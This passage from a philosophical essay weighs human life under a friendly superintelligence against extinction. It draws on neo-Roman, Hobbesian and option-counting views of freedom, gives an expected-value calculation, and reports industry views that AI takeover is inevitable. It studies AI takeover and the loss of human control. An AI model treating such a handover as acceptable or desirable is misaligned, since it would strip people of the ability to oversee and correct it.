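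None of the leaders said publicly how people could keep control of something far more capable than they are. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball had told a Harvard audience in October that many people in the industry expect AI to take over institutions because they think it inevitable, not good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most of the companies know a handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer, and that the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. The phrase "human control" also does not specify which humans would have it. If a superintelligence obeyed the head of one company, everyone else would be subject to that person's will.

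### Compared with extinction

Many who expect a handover accept it because they fear something worse. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence from coming, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die.

A neo-Roman writer who calls life under a friendly superintelligence a grave loss is comparing it with a free life, while the employee is comparing it with no life at all. Simple arithmetic shows how much this difference matters. Suppose human extinction has a value of 0, life without a superintelligence has a value of 1, and life under a friendly superintelligence has a value of *v*. If an attempt to build one has a probability *p* of killing everyone and otherwise succeeds, its expected value is (1 − *p*)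 × *v*.

If the loss of freedom outweighs everything that the superintelligence provides, *v* is less than 1, and the attempt is a mistake however small *p* is. Luck compares this to air travel. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with their release after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home however small the risk of a crash. If cures and prosperity outweigh the lost freedom, *v* is greater than 1, and whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on *p*. According to Teslo, many people in San Francisco put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or higher. At 10 percent, *v* would have to be more than about 1.11 to make the attempt worthwhile, and at 50 percent, more than 2.

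Luck adds in a footnote that his point assumes the other options are no worse. The employee thinks that staying at home is no longer possible. If the employee is right, the only options left are a friendly superintelligence and extinction, and people should prefer the first as long as *v* is greater than 0. Sparrow's argument gives people a reason to think that *v* is less than 1. To show that extinction would be better, Sparrow would also have to claim that an unfree life is worse than none, which he does not. He allows that people might sometimes have to agree to become an AI's pets, but says that they should regard the prospect as a threat, not a promise.

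The neo-Roman tradition offers some support for the stronger premise. The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that slavery is almost comparable to death, and the tradition's heroes include Cato, who killed himself rather than live under Julius Caesar. But Ulpian was commenting on marriage law, under which enslavement ended a marriage just as death did. Cato gave up only his own life, and he left behind other Romans who might still recover their liberty. Someone who preferred extinction to a gentle master would be choosing death for everybody, including children and everyone who would rather live. Most people enslaved under masters far crueller than a friendly superintelligence chose to go on living, which is strong evidence that an unfree life can be worth having. Sidney also thought that some kinds of servitude are much more miserable than others, which suggests that the mildest kind might be bearable.

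An unfree people can sometimes become free again, which is another reason to prefer unfreedom to extinction. This reason would be much weaker under a superintelligence that nobody could ever remove. People would still have friends, work and raise children, though a neo-Roman writer would say they did all of this by the superintelligence's permission.

Hobbes would easily choose rule by a friendly superintelligence over extinction, since he thought people submit to a ruler in order to stay alive. By his definition, anyone the superintelligence left alone would also be free. Carter and Kramer would make the same choice by counting options, since extinction closes all of them. Luck could say that life under the right kind of dominator might be good, and that whether life was good under the wrong kind would depend on what the dominator did.

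Hobbes and Sidney would still disagree about people who accepted a friendly master to escape extinction. Hobbes would say that they had acted freely, like the man who throws his goods overboard in a storm, and that any promise they made to obey would bind them. Sidney could agree that they had chosen sensibly, but he would say that they had chosen slavery, like people who offer their own ear to be nailed to the post.
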